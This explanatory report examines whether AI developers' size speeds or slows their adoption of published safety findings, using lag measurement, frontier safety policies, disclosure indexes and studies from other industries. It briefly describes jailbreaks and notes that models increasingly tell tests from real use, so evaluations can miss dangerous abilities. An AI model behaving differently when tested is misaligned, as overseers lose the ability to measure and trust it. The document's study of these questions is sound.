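# Does Organizational Size Help or Hinder How Fast AI Developers Adopt New Safety Findings?

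## The question, and the kinds of developer it compares

Companies that build AI models learn about safety partly from published research. Academics, independent testers and the companies' own scientists publish new safeguards, new ways to get around safeguards, tests for dangerous abilities, and tools for examining a model's internal workings. Most of this work is free to read, but companies differ a great deal in whether and how soon they use it.

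Researchers worry about models that can carry out AI research by themselves, because such a model could speed up the development of its successors beyond what people can check. They have published tests for this ability that any developer can run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests its strongest models for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and gave none an overall grade above C+. Its expert reviewers called Anthropic's evaluations of this ability solid, but they had no data on it from xAI, which makes the Grok models. xAI may have run such tests without publishing the results. It was one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Both companies had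 access to the same research, but on the public record only Anthropic acted on it.

Neither company is small, so comparing them cannot show much about the effect of size. The comparison does raise the question of why one developer adopts a finding that another does not, and how much of the difference is due to size. Size could plausibly help or hinder adoption. A large company can employ people just to read and test new safety research, but it also has more products to change and more managers who must approve each change. A company with thirty engineers can change its product in an afternoon, but only if one of them has read the research. No published study appears to measure which effect is larger among AI developers, so anyone who wants an answer has to piece it together from dated model releases, company documents and research on how organizations in other industries adopt new practices.

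### From a published finding to a working safeguard

A safety finding is a published result that could make an AI system safer. It may be a flaw, a defense, an evaluation or a tool. A flaw is a weakness in existing systems. For example, researchers might discover that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Zulu. The Zulu request is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A defense is a method of preventing harm, such as a second, smaller model that reads every request and blocks the ones asking how to make nerve gas. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example with an exam on the practical laboratory skills needed to grow a dangerous virus. A tool helps people inspect or monitor a model, such as a program that reads the model's internal signals while it works and raises an alarm when they resemble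 signals recorded during deliberate deception.

How a developer uses a finding depends on what kind it is. A developer can install a defense more or less as published, but if the finding is a flaw, the developer has to find or invent a remedy. An evaluation protects people only once its result affects what the developer does next.

Suppose a university group publishes the blocking model described above. Before it can protect anyone, somebody at a developer must notice the paper among the thousands that appear every month and see that it is relevant to the company's product. The paper will usually report results on other models, often smaller ones, so an engineer must then repeat the experiment on the company's model with realistic traffic, counting both the attacks that get through and the chemistry students the blocker turns away by mistake.

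Next comes the bill. The blocker uses computing power on every request, engineers spend weeks on it, and customers with harmless questions may leave if it refuses them too often. A person with a budget has to accept all that. After this the engineers build the defense into the live service. (For an evaluation, the equivalent step is to tie the result to the decision to release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute faulted xAI on exactly this point, because they found no procedure connecting a breached danger threshold to a decision about deployment.)

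Finally, the developer has to keep the safety measure working. Attackers learn what gets past the blocker, and each new model behaves a little differently, so the blocker needs retraining. Evaluations also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability it would once have caught.

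A finding can stall at any of these steps, and there is no reason to expect size to matter equally at each. Money and specialists should help a developer notice a finding, test it and pay for the change, but building the change in might well go faster where fewer people have to approve it. This is an inference from how companies generally work, and AI developers could differ.

Adoption means using a finding in a model or product that people can use, or in the decision to release it. A pledge does not count, because a company can publish a good safety policy and not follow it. Pledges are common. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025. Such a policy sets out how a company will test its strongest models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have one, while the Future of Life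 Institute found none from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Several companies went further than a pledge in 2025. After testing new models before release, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released them with additional safeguards, which counts as adoption.

### Weights, APIs and system cards

A developer's options for acting on a safety finding depend on how it delivers its model. A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training and stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

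Many developers keep the model's weights on their own computers and offer access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends text to those computers and receives the model's reply. Chat apps such as ChatGPT work in much the same way. This arrangement lets the developer keep control of the model after release. It can add a filter that applies to every user the same day, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model.

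An open-weight developer lets anyone download the model's weights. Users can then run the model on their own machines, study it and modify it without asking. The developer loses most of its control after release. It cannot recall the copies or see what people type into them, and a flaw discovered a month later stays in every copy whose owner does not replace it. The developer has to build any defense into the weights before release or leave it to the people who run the model. A determined user may be able to train away a defense built into the weights.

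A developer of either kind may publish a system card, or model card, with a new model, describing the model's tests, limits and safeguards. System cards are the main public evidence of which findings a developer has used, but the company writes them and decides what to leave out.

### What "size" means

Google is clearly bigger than a ten-person startup, but how the leading developers rank by size depends on what one counts. Anthropic and OpenAI illustrate this well because both publish or leak enough figures to compare.

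Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had 4,500 in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). If OpenAI has kept to that plan, it probably has more employees than Anthropic now. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), while OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

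OpenAI leads again in computing power, which limits both how many experiments a company can run and how many extra safeguards it can run on each request. Computing power is usually measured in H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s and OpenAI had significantly more. These figures are best guesses and are a year old, and the industry has grown enormously since.

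Parent companies also make a developer's size harder to define. Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. But Google DeepMind, which develops Google's leading models, can't use all of Google's chips, because Google rents many of them to cloud customers and uses others for its other products. Epoch AI is unsure whether the AI labs at Google and Meta use even half of the chips their parent companies own. Google seems the better unit for comparing legal advice, security staff and the ability to absorb a loss, but Google DeepMind is the right unit for comparing how many researchers might read a given paper.

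The most relevant measure of size would be the number of people who work on safety, because they are the ones who notice new findings and test them. Companies are least inclined to publish that number, so outsiders have to rely on impressions. The Future of Life Institute describes a division of labor at Alibaba between the team behind its Qwen models and its security team, and it saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company with few safety staff can evidently still be large by other measures. xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, and before that acquisition it was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs.

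A developer's size also changes over time, so a fair comparison has to use its size when the finding came out. Anthropic employed roughly 940 people at the end of 2024, less than a fifth of its staff in September 2026. A jailbreak published in December 2024 therefore reached a much smaller organization than one published 21 months later.

### Large labs, startups and the companies between

A large lab trains leading models and has either thousands of staff or the backing of a very large company. Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and xAI qualify at least through their parent companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are no longer startups, though people still sometimes call them that. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a valuation that few companies have reached. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes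 plans to sell 825 million shares in an initial public offering, at an estimated $70 to $78 each.

A startup is a young company with at most a few hundred staff. Some startups train their own models, including AI21 and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers, among them these two, Google and OpenAI, on how much they disclose.

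Far more startups train no model of their own and build products on other companies' models. Even among firms of the same size, the safety work this leaves them can differ. For example, a five-person firm selling an assistant that reviews contracts might send each clause to Claude through Anthropic's API. It would then benefit from the defenses Anthropic runs on that service as soon as Anthropic switches them on, without anyone at the firm having to read the research. If the firm instead ran a downloaded Qwen model on its own server, it would get whatever safety training Alibaba had built into the weights and would have to add any other defenses itself.

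DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France are hard to classify. Each trains models that people use around the world and is far smaller than Google or Alibaba, but may have outgrown the few hundred staff that mark a startup. It seems more accurate to leave them in between than to assign them to either category.

Both large and small developers can be open or closed. Stanford CRFM classed five of its 13 companies as open-weight developers and eight as closed. The open group includes Meta and Alibaba, which are huge, and the smaller DeepSeek. Many startups are closed, including Midjourney, which makes image models. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed but have released the weights of smaller ones.

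| Developer | Evidence of size | Kind | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 staff (September 2026); $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | Large lab | Closed |
| OpenAI | 4,500 staff (March 2026), 8,000 planned for the end of 2026; $10 billion revenue in the third quarter | Large lab | Leading models closed, some smaller ones open |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power | Large lab | Leading models closed, some smaller ones open |
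| Meta | AI labs inside one of the five biggest US owners of data centers | Large lab | Has released open weights (Llama) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Large lab | Leading models closed, some older ones open |
| Alibaba | AI teams inside a very large technology company | Large lab | Many open models (Qwen) |
| DeepSeek | Much smaller than Alibaba | In between | Open |
| Z.ai | Much smaller than Alibaba | In between | Many open models (GLM) |
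| Mistral | Much smaller than Google | In between | Some models open, some closed |
| AI21 | Small model maker | Startup | Has released open weights (Jamba) |
| Writer | Small model maker | Startup | Leading models closed |

A careless comparison would go wrong because the last two columns overlap. Suppose big closed labs deployed some defense sooner than small open-weight developers. Size could be the reason, but so could the fact that a closed lab can add a filter to a running service in a day. To separate the two effects, one would compare Google with Alibaba, which are both enormous but differ in openness, or Anthropic with Writer, which both keep their leading models closed but differ in almost every sense of "size".

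## How the delay between a finding and its use can be measured

A developer's adoption lag is the time between the date a safety finding becomes public and the date of the developer's first documented use of it. If a university group publishes a jailbreak defense on March 1, and a developer first documents using it in a system card on September 1, the lag is six months. Either date can be misleading, and a developer that never uses the defense has no adoption date.

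### Where the dates mislead

The developer in this example may have switched the defense on in April and not mentioned it until September, in which case its true lag was one month. Companies have a good reason to stay quiet, because describing a safeguard also helps the people trying to get past it. Developers differ a great deal in how much they disclose, so silent adoption inflates the measured lag more for some than for others. This could make a comparison between large and small companies unfair.

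The engineers may also have invented the same defense without seeing the paper. In that case, the six months would not measure how quickly the company adopts outside research. A citation in the system card would help distinguish the two cases, but companies don't have to include one.

Labs sometimes use a finding before it is published, which makes the delay negative. If a company has already run a method for six months when its researchers publish it, the delay is minus six months. Most negative delays would probably belong to large labs, because they can afford research teams and most startups can't. Including these delays in an average would make large labs seem quick to adopt research when they had produced it themselves. It seems fairer to exclude the lab that invented a method and measure the delay only for other labs.

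Partial use is harder to handle. A developer might run the defense only on its most expensive model, or only for questions about biology. If the delay is measured to the first documented use, it ends even if nine in ten users still have no protection. This makes companies with many products look faster. Suppose each product team has a 10% chance of adopting the defense in a given month. A startup with one product then has a 10% chance of counting as an adopter that month, while a company with ten independent teams has a 65% chance, even though each team is equally likely to adopt it. Anyone measuring lags should decide beforehand how much use counts as adoption, and preferably record when the defense reached the company's main product.

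### Developers that never adopt

Some developers will not have used the finding by the time a study ends. These cases are censored, meaning that only a minimum lag is known. Leaving them out of the average makes whichever group has more of them look faster than it is. If one startup in ten adopts a defense after two months and the other nine never do, the average lag among adopting startups is two months.

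The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Here it estimates S(t), the share of developers that still have not adopted a finding at time t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all adoption dates up to t

On each date, d is the number of developers that adopt the finding, and n is the number that the study was still following and that had not adopted it before. The fraction 1 − d/n is the share of those n developers that did not adopt on that date. Multiplying the fractions for all the dates gives the share that had still not adopted by the end of the last date.

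In a hypothetical study of ten developers, two adopt a defense in month three, so the first fraction, the share still without it, is 8/10. In month five another developer stops training models, and the study can no longer follow it. Three of the remaining seven adopt in month eight, so the second fraction is 4/7. Multiplying the two fractions gives an estimate that about 46% of developers have not adopted the defense by then. Counting the developer that left as a permanent non-adopter would give 50%, and deleting it from the start would give 44%. The estimator counts it as a non-adopter for the five months it was observed and excludes it afterwards.

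This method works only if the developers that can no longer be tracked were about as likely to adopt the finding as those that can. That is doubtful when a company disappears because it ran out of money, which happens more often to startups than to large companies like Google.

### A worked example: frontier safety policies

Frontier safety policies are convenient for practicing this measurement because companies publish them. The policies are pledges, so publishing one does not count as adoption, but the delay is calculated the same way.

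METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023. Anthropic's first dates from that September, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish such policies. Their deadline was February 10, 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined three days before the deadline, MLex (2025) reported. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a policy by December 2025.

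METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and an entry dated February 2025 named eight companies. A policy may have been public for some time before METR listed it, so the counts below are minimums and the shares are maximums.

| Date | Signatories known to have a policy | Share without one (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 of 20 | 95% |
| August 2024 | 3 of 20 | 85% |
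| February 2025 | 8 of 20 | 60% |
| December 2025 | 12 of 20 | 40% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share of companies still without a published framework in December 2025 is 19/20 × 17/19 × 12/17 × 8/12 = 8/20, or 40%. This matches a simple count because no company had been lost to follow-up by then. The estimator becomes useful after that date, because nobody has rechecked all eight remaining companies on the same day. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework on June 3, 2026. For the other six, the last check used here is METR's December 2025 list, so they are censored from then on. The estimate stays at 40% into June 2026, but only two companies are still under observation by then.

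Size seems to matter a lot in these figures. The table below counts a signatory as large if it has thousands of staff or belongs to a very large company. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the holdouts.

| Signatories | Published a policy by December 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Large (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung |
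| Smaller (8) | Cohere, Magic | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) |

Two of the twelve large signatories (17%) had no policy, compared with six of the eight smaller ones (75%). If the twelve policies had been distributed at random among the twenty companies, the smaller eight would have had two or fewer only about 1.5% of the time. Of the two large companies without a policy, IBM had summarized its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

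Magic, a small startup that develops coding models, is an exception. Its policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves, and models that help with biological weapons. Meta's policy covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A company can evidently write such a policy without thousands of employees.

The gap should be read cautiously for several reasons. Anthropic counts as large in the table because of its present size, but it was much smaller when it published its first policy. Moving it to the smaller group changes the share without a policy to 18% for large companies and 67% for smaller ones. Size also overlaps with nationality. Three of the six smaller signatories without a policy (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) are Chinese, and no large Chinese company signed. Two of the five smaller signatories from other countries had a policy. The state-funded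 Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is also hard to place in either group.

Companies also chose whether to sign. Alibaba is very large, but it neither signed nor published a framework, so it is not in the table. DeepSeek did not sign either. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk around the start of December 2026. Anthropic had published its policy more than three years earlier.

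Comparisons of this kind will be harder to interpret from 2026 on, because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If big companies then publish more policies than small ones, the reason may simply be that the law applies to them.

### A policy is not yet a practice

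Counting policies treats very different documents as equal. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Magic scored 11% and Cohere 8%, while Naver, a big South Korean internet company, scored only 10%. Cohere's policy covers risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs but hardly mentions catastrophic risk. According to METR, only nine of the twelve policies define capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Counting only those nine leaves eight of the twelve large signatories and one of the eight smaller ones, Magic.

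Even a detailed policy may describe things the company has not done. Magic, for example, promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. They also found that xAI's final policy of August 2025 left out specific thresholds that were in the draft, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability.

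Measuring adoption properly requires the date on which each safeguard or test came into use. A policy's publication date is a poor substitute, because a safeguard can come into use before or after it. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of how far five large signatories had carried out their frameworks, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their measures into operation, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still in progress. The rating for Anthropic rests on the company's own survey answer. MiniMax had published no framework by December 2025, yet it said publicly a year later that it had restricted some capabilities in the general release of its M4 model, according to Ma.

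Companies can also withdraw a promise. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026. The Kaplan-Meier curve doesn't show these reversals, because it stops tracking developers once they adopt a measure. A study of present protection needs a second curve showing how long adopters keep a measure.

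### How release frequency can pass for size

Many safety findings reach users only when a developer releases a new model. A developer that releases models often therefore has more chances to adopt findings, which can make it seem more eager to adopt them than it is.

Suppose every release has a 50% chance of including a certain finding, whichever developer makes it. Half of all developers will include it in their first release after publication, a quarter in their second, an eighth in their third and so on. The expected wait is one divided by the chance per release, which here is two releases. If the next release is one full interval away, that wait is two months for a developer that releases a model every month and two years for one that releases a model every year. The second lag is twelve times the first, although the two developers are equally willing to use the finding.

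If large labs release more often than startups, they will have more chances to adopt a finding, which will make size look helpful. Size could also look like a hindrance, since a startup may update its one product every week while a large lab spends months preparing a model. A closed developer can also add a filter between model releases. A fair comparison therefore measures delay by the number of opportunities each developer had to make the change.

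Rose and Joskow (1988), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, measured a similar delay among 144 American electric utilities that built steam generating units between 1950 and 1980. They examined how soon each utility first used two designs that burned less fuel by running at higher steam pressure. Hardly any utility would scrap a working plant to save 2 to 5 percent on fuel, so utilities faced the choice only when they needed a new unit.

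Their example has two utilities, one with 1,000 megawatts of capacity and one with 100, each growing by 10 percent a year. New units are 100 megawatts each. The large utility will build one next year, but the small one may not need one for ten years. Even if both choose the new design at their first opportunity, the large utility will appear to adopt it about nine years sooner.

Rose and Joskow removed this effect by separately estimating how likely a utility was to build in a given year and how likely it was to choose the new design if it built. For the less radical of the two designs, which 93 of the utilities eventually used, the correction halved the estimated effect of size. The other half remained, so large utilities were quicker to adopt the design even after accounting for how often they built. For the more radical design, which only 39 utilities ever used, the correction changed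 the size effect by no more than 10 to 20 percent. In the journal version, Rose and Joskow (1990) say that conventional methods may overstate size effects "by as much as a factor of two".

Correcting for building opportunities also let Rose and Joskow see that investor-owned utilities adopted the less radical design sooner than utilities owned by governments or cooperatives. Public and cooperative utilities tended to be small, so the uncorrected estimates of the effect of size probably included part of the effect of ownership. Estimates for AI developers could similarly mix the effects of size and openness if open-weight developers tend to be smaller than closed ones.

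The equivalent study of AI developers would list every release after a finding became public, note whether it used the finding, and compare the share of releases that did across developers. A developer that releases yearly and includes a defense in its first model after publication would then score higher than one that releases monthly and takes until its fifth. The yearly developer's users may still wait longer for protection, so the lag in months, which measures how long people were exposed, is also worth reporting. The share of releases is the better guide to how willing the developer was to adopt the finding.

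The comparison with power stations is imperfect. A utility decides to build because demand grows, and Rose and Joskow could reasonably assume that this decision did not depend on the choice of design. But an AI developer may delay a release because a safety measure isn't ready, in which case its care would reduce its number of releases.

### What company documents reveal

The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 shows how much developers vary in what they disclose about themselves. It scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or does not. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the mean as 40.69, which its summary rounds down to 40 and Stanford CRFM's web page for the index rounds up to 41.

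A high disclosure score does not guarantee safety. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, yet METR lists it among the companies without a framework for severe risks. Many of the indicators cover matters that have little to do with safeguards, such as where training data came from and how much energy training used. A company could therefore do well on them with a dangerous model or badly with a well-protected one.

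The scores have no simple relation to company size. IBM and the two startups Writer and AI21 averaged 78, while the middle group, which includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon) scored well above the rest. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, though the index does not test that explanation. A study that measured adoption lags from documents could therefore find that the two startups were faster than Google when they had only disclosed more.

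Openness is also a misleading guide to how much a developer discloses. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but only because IBM and AI21 averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, slightly below the closed developers' average of about 35.

Scores also depend on who prepared the report. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and they scored considerably higher than the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, for which the researchers collected public information. Companies can also become less open from one year to the next. In 2024, AI21 published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. When a safeguard disappears from a system card, it is hard to know whether the company removed it or just stopped mentioning it.

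A careful study would record "unknown" when a developer's documents don't mention a finding, and conclude that the developer hasn't adopted it only with positive evidence, such as an outside test showing that a published jailbreak still works. If a test in May finds no defense and a system card in September describes one, the developer adopted it between those dates. A four-month range is less precise than a single date, but it avoids making a developer look slow just because it writes short system cards.

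## What research on other industries found about size and adoption

Since at least the 1960s, researchers have compared how large and small organizations adopt new technology, in industries such as banking, steel and power. On average the large ones adopt somewhat more, but the studies disagree a great deal. In *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations*, Vagnani and Volpe (2017) recall a colleague's 1994 remark that the most consistent result of innovation research was its inconsistency. The results vary partly because a growing organization gains both the means to adopt new things and reasons to be slow about it.

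### Resources and inertia

The case for large organizations is often named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 shifted his focus from lone entrepreneurs to corporate research. Bachmann and Kataishi (2025), in *Firm Size and Innovative Performance*, collect the usual arguments. A big firm can spread the fixed cost of research over more sales, survive a failed experiment and pay enough to attract good specialists. It can also use what it learns in more products.

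Specialists also help an organization learn from outside research. In a 1990 paper, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for an organization's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to use. They argued that this ability depends mainly on what the organization already knows. A research department therefore makes its own discoveries and also has people who can understand everyone else's. An engineer who has built three jailbreak filters can read a paper about a fourth and guess which of its results will fail on real traffic, but the same paper may be nearly useless to a company where nobody has built one.

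Big firms tend to have more of this ability, as Bachmann and Kataishi note, but they have it only in fields where they employ people. SpaceX's rocket engineers, for example, are unlikely to help xAI understand a paper on jailbreaks.

The opposing case rests on structural inertia, a term from a 1984 paper by Michael Hannan and John Freeman. They argued that customers and investors favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Fixed routines make this possible but also make the organization hard to change. An organization has high inertia, in their sense, if it reorganizes much more slowly than its surroundings change. Three months would be quick for approving a new furnace, but several new jailbreaks could appear while an AI developer spent that long approving a filter.

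In *The Process of Innovation Assimilation by Firms in Different Countries*, Zhu, Kraemer and Xu (2006) describe inertia in large firms' computing: incompatible old systems, decisions that pass up a hierarchy and many departments that must coordinate.

Large organizations also have more to lose from a mistake. This is usually listed as a reason they adopt changes slowly, but it could either slow or speed their adoption of safety measures. A company with hundreds of millions of users will hesitate to install a filter that might break its service. But it also has more to lose than a startup with few assets if its model helps somebody build a weapon, which is a reason to install the filter.

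### What the averages show

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, which in this field are mostly correlations. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. A company's size would predict its adoption record perfectly at a correlation of 1 and not at all at 0.

In 1992, Fariborz Damanpour pooled 36 correlations from 20 studies and found an overall positive relationship between size and innovation, which was stronger in manufacturing and in for-profit firms. Camisón-Zornoza, Lapiedra-Alcamí and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-analysis of Innovation and Organizational Size*, repeated his analysis with 87 correlations from 53 studies and confirmed the positive relationship. They attribute the contradictions between earlier studies to the different ways researchers measured size and innovation.

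*Does Innovation Mediate Firm Performance?*, by Vincent, Bharadwaj and Challagalla, has the most useful figures on how strongly size is related to innovation. It covers research from 1980 to 2003. Across 73 samples, the mean correlation between the two was 0.21, or 0.16 after weighting the samples by number of respondents and correcting for measurement error. Size therefore accounts for about 4.4% of the variation in innovation by the first figure and 2.6% by the second.

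These are small numbers. If size and innovation both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.16, the larger of two randomly chosen organizations will be the more innovative one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But AI developers differ in size far more than two random firms do, and size is a better predictor when the gap is larger. If one organization is among the largest 2% and the other among the smallest 2%, the larger will be more innovative roughly two-thirds of the time.

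In the same meta-analysis, several other characteristics correlated with innovation about as strongly as size did. The correlation was 0.15 for an organization's resources and 0.20 for the presence of a champion, someone inside the organization who pushes for the innovation. Having one engineer who champions a safety finding might therefore matter as much to its adoption as the developer's size, although none of these correlations proves causation.

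Journals may prefer to publish positive results, which would inflate such averages. *Desempenho inovador e tamanho da empresa*, which covers 880 estimates from 125 articles on industrial firms, found signs of this bias, but the effect of size remained positive after correcting for it. Bachmann and Kataishi also found a positive average effect in 655 estimates from 95 studies published between 1993 and 2017.

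Both of these analyses concern innovative performance, which includes inventing things as well as adopting them. Bachmann and Kataishi point out that large firms look better when researchers measure inputs, such as research spending, while smaller firms sometimes look better when researchers count new products. The choice of measure could also skew comparisons of AI developers. Ranking them by the number of safety papers they publish would favor Google over a startup that has published nothing but blocks every known jailbreak.

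In *Organizational Complexity and Innovation* (1996), Damanpour tested how 14 circumstances change the effects of an organization's size and structural complexity on innovation. The link between size and innovation depended on how researchers defined size, how uncertain the environment was, whether the organizations provided services or ran for profit, and whether the innovations were technical or were products. Vincent and colleagues also found a strong link in manufacturing and a weaker one in services. Most AI developers run for profit, which should strengthen the effect of size if the 1992 result still holds, but those that offer their models through an API are selling a service, which should weaken it.

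Research on information technology, which is closer to AI, suggests that total size may be the wrong thing to measure. *A meta-analysis of relationships between organizational characteristics and IT innovation adoption* compared how strongly ten characteristics were linked to adoption. Readiness for the technology had the strongest link, the size of the information systems department had a moderate link, and resources and expertise in information technology had only weak links. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the information systems department is the safety team.

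### Cash machines and steel furnaces

These averages mix hospital equipment with factory software. Studies of one invention in one industry avoid that problem, and some also record when each firm adopted the invention.

Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, studied how American banks adopted automatic teller machines. They estimated the chance that a bank without the machines would adopt them at any given time, so their analysis included banks that never did. Larger banks were more likely to adopt, all else equal, and so were banks in local markets with few competitors. Size also seems to matter in Britain, where Gourlay and Pentecost (2002), in *The Determinants of Technology Diffusion*, followed financial firms from 1972 to 1997 and found that firm size was among the main factors in the machines' spread.

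Larger banks may have adopted cash machines earlier partly for a reason specific to that technology. A bank card is more valuable to customers who can use it in more places, so a bank with many branches gains more from installing cash machines. *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects* found that banks with more branches did adopt earlier. Some safety tools might also be more useful to larger developers. A developer with more users sees more attacks, so a monitoring system that learns from attacks would improve faster there. A published list of dangerous test questions would not improve with more users.

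In steel, the result went the other way. The basic oxygen furnace replaced the open hearth furnace after the Second World War, and Oster (1982), in *The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms*, examined which American plants switched and when. The timing depended partly on how profitable the new furnace was at each plant and partly on the size of the firm that owned it. According to Rose and Joskow, plants owned by large firms tended to switch later, other things equal. Large steelmakers also tended to adopt continuous casting later, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

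The findings on banks and steelmakers may conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies counted different things. Oster looked at individual plants, so a firm did not seem quicker to adopt just because it owned more of them. Hannan and McDowell looked at whole banks and, as Rose and Joskow point out, did not correct for large banks having more opportunities to adopt. Some of the large banks' lead could therefore come from the same bias that doubled the apparent effect of size among power companies.

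In 1968, Edwin Mansfield, an early researcher in this field, proposed calling a large firm more progressive only if it responded faster than an equivalent number of small, independent firms would. Suppose Google has twenty AI products and one of them uses a new defense within six months. Google would meet Mansfield's standard only if it beat the fastest of twenty startups with one product each. This test is demanding, and few comparisons of AI developers apply anything like it.

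### Buying a technology and relying on it

Most research on adoption stops at the point when an organization acquires a new technology, but organizations can acquire a technology and then make little use of it. Zhu and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of firms had adopted software for planning their supplies of materials, but only 27% had made it part of planning their production capacity. In another survey, 42% of firms had adopted tools that automate parts of software development, but only 7% used them in at least a quarter of their projects.

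If AI safety works the same way, it matters whether large organizations are worse than small ones at moving from first use to general use.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with a telephone survey of 1,857 firms in ten economies, from Brazil to the United States, in early 2002. The innovation was doing business over the internet. They divided its adoption into three stages and measured each separately:

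- For initiation, they asked how highly the firm had rated the benefits before it started.
- For adoption, they counted how many of seven activities, such as marketing and procurement, the firm used the internet for.
- For routine use, they asked what share of its sales, services and purchases took place online.

They measured size by number of employees. The table shows the correlation between size and each stage, then the effect of size with six other factors held constant, including the firm's technical resources and the competition it faced.

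| Stage | Correlation with size | Share of variation | Effect of size with other factors constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 0.11 | 1.2% | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Adoption | 0.12 | 1.4% | −0.12 |
| Routine use | 0.05 (could be chance) | 0.3% | −0.14 |

Large firms used the internet for slightly more activities than small ones, but did hardly any more of their business on it. When technical resources were equal, large firms did worse than small ones at both later stages. Zhu and colleagues had expected size to help adoption, so the negative effect there surprised them. They attribute it to inertia, which they think is most of what "size" still measures once the model accounts for resources.

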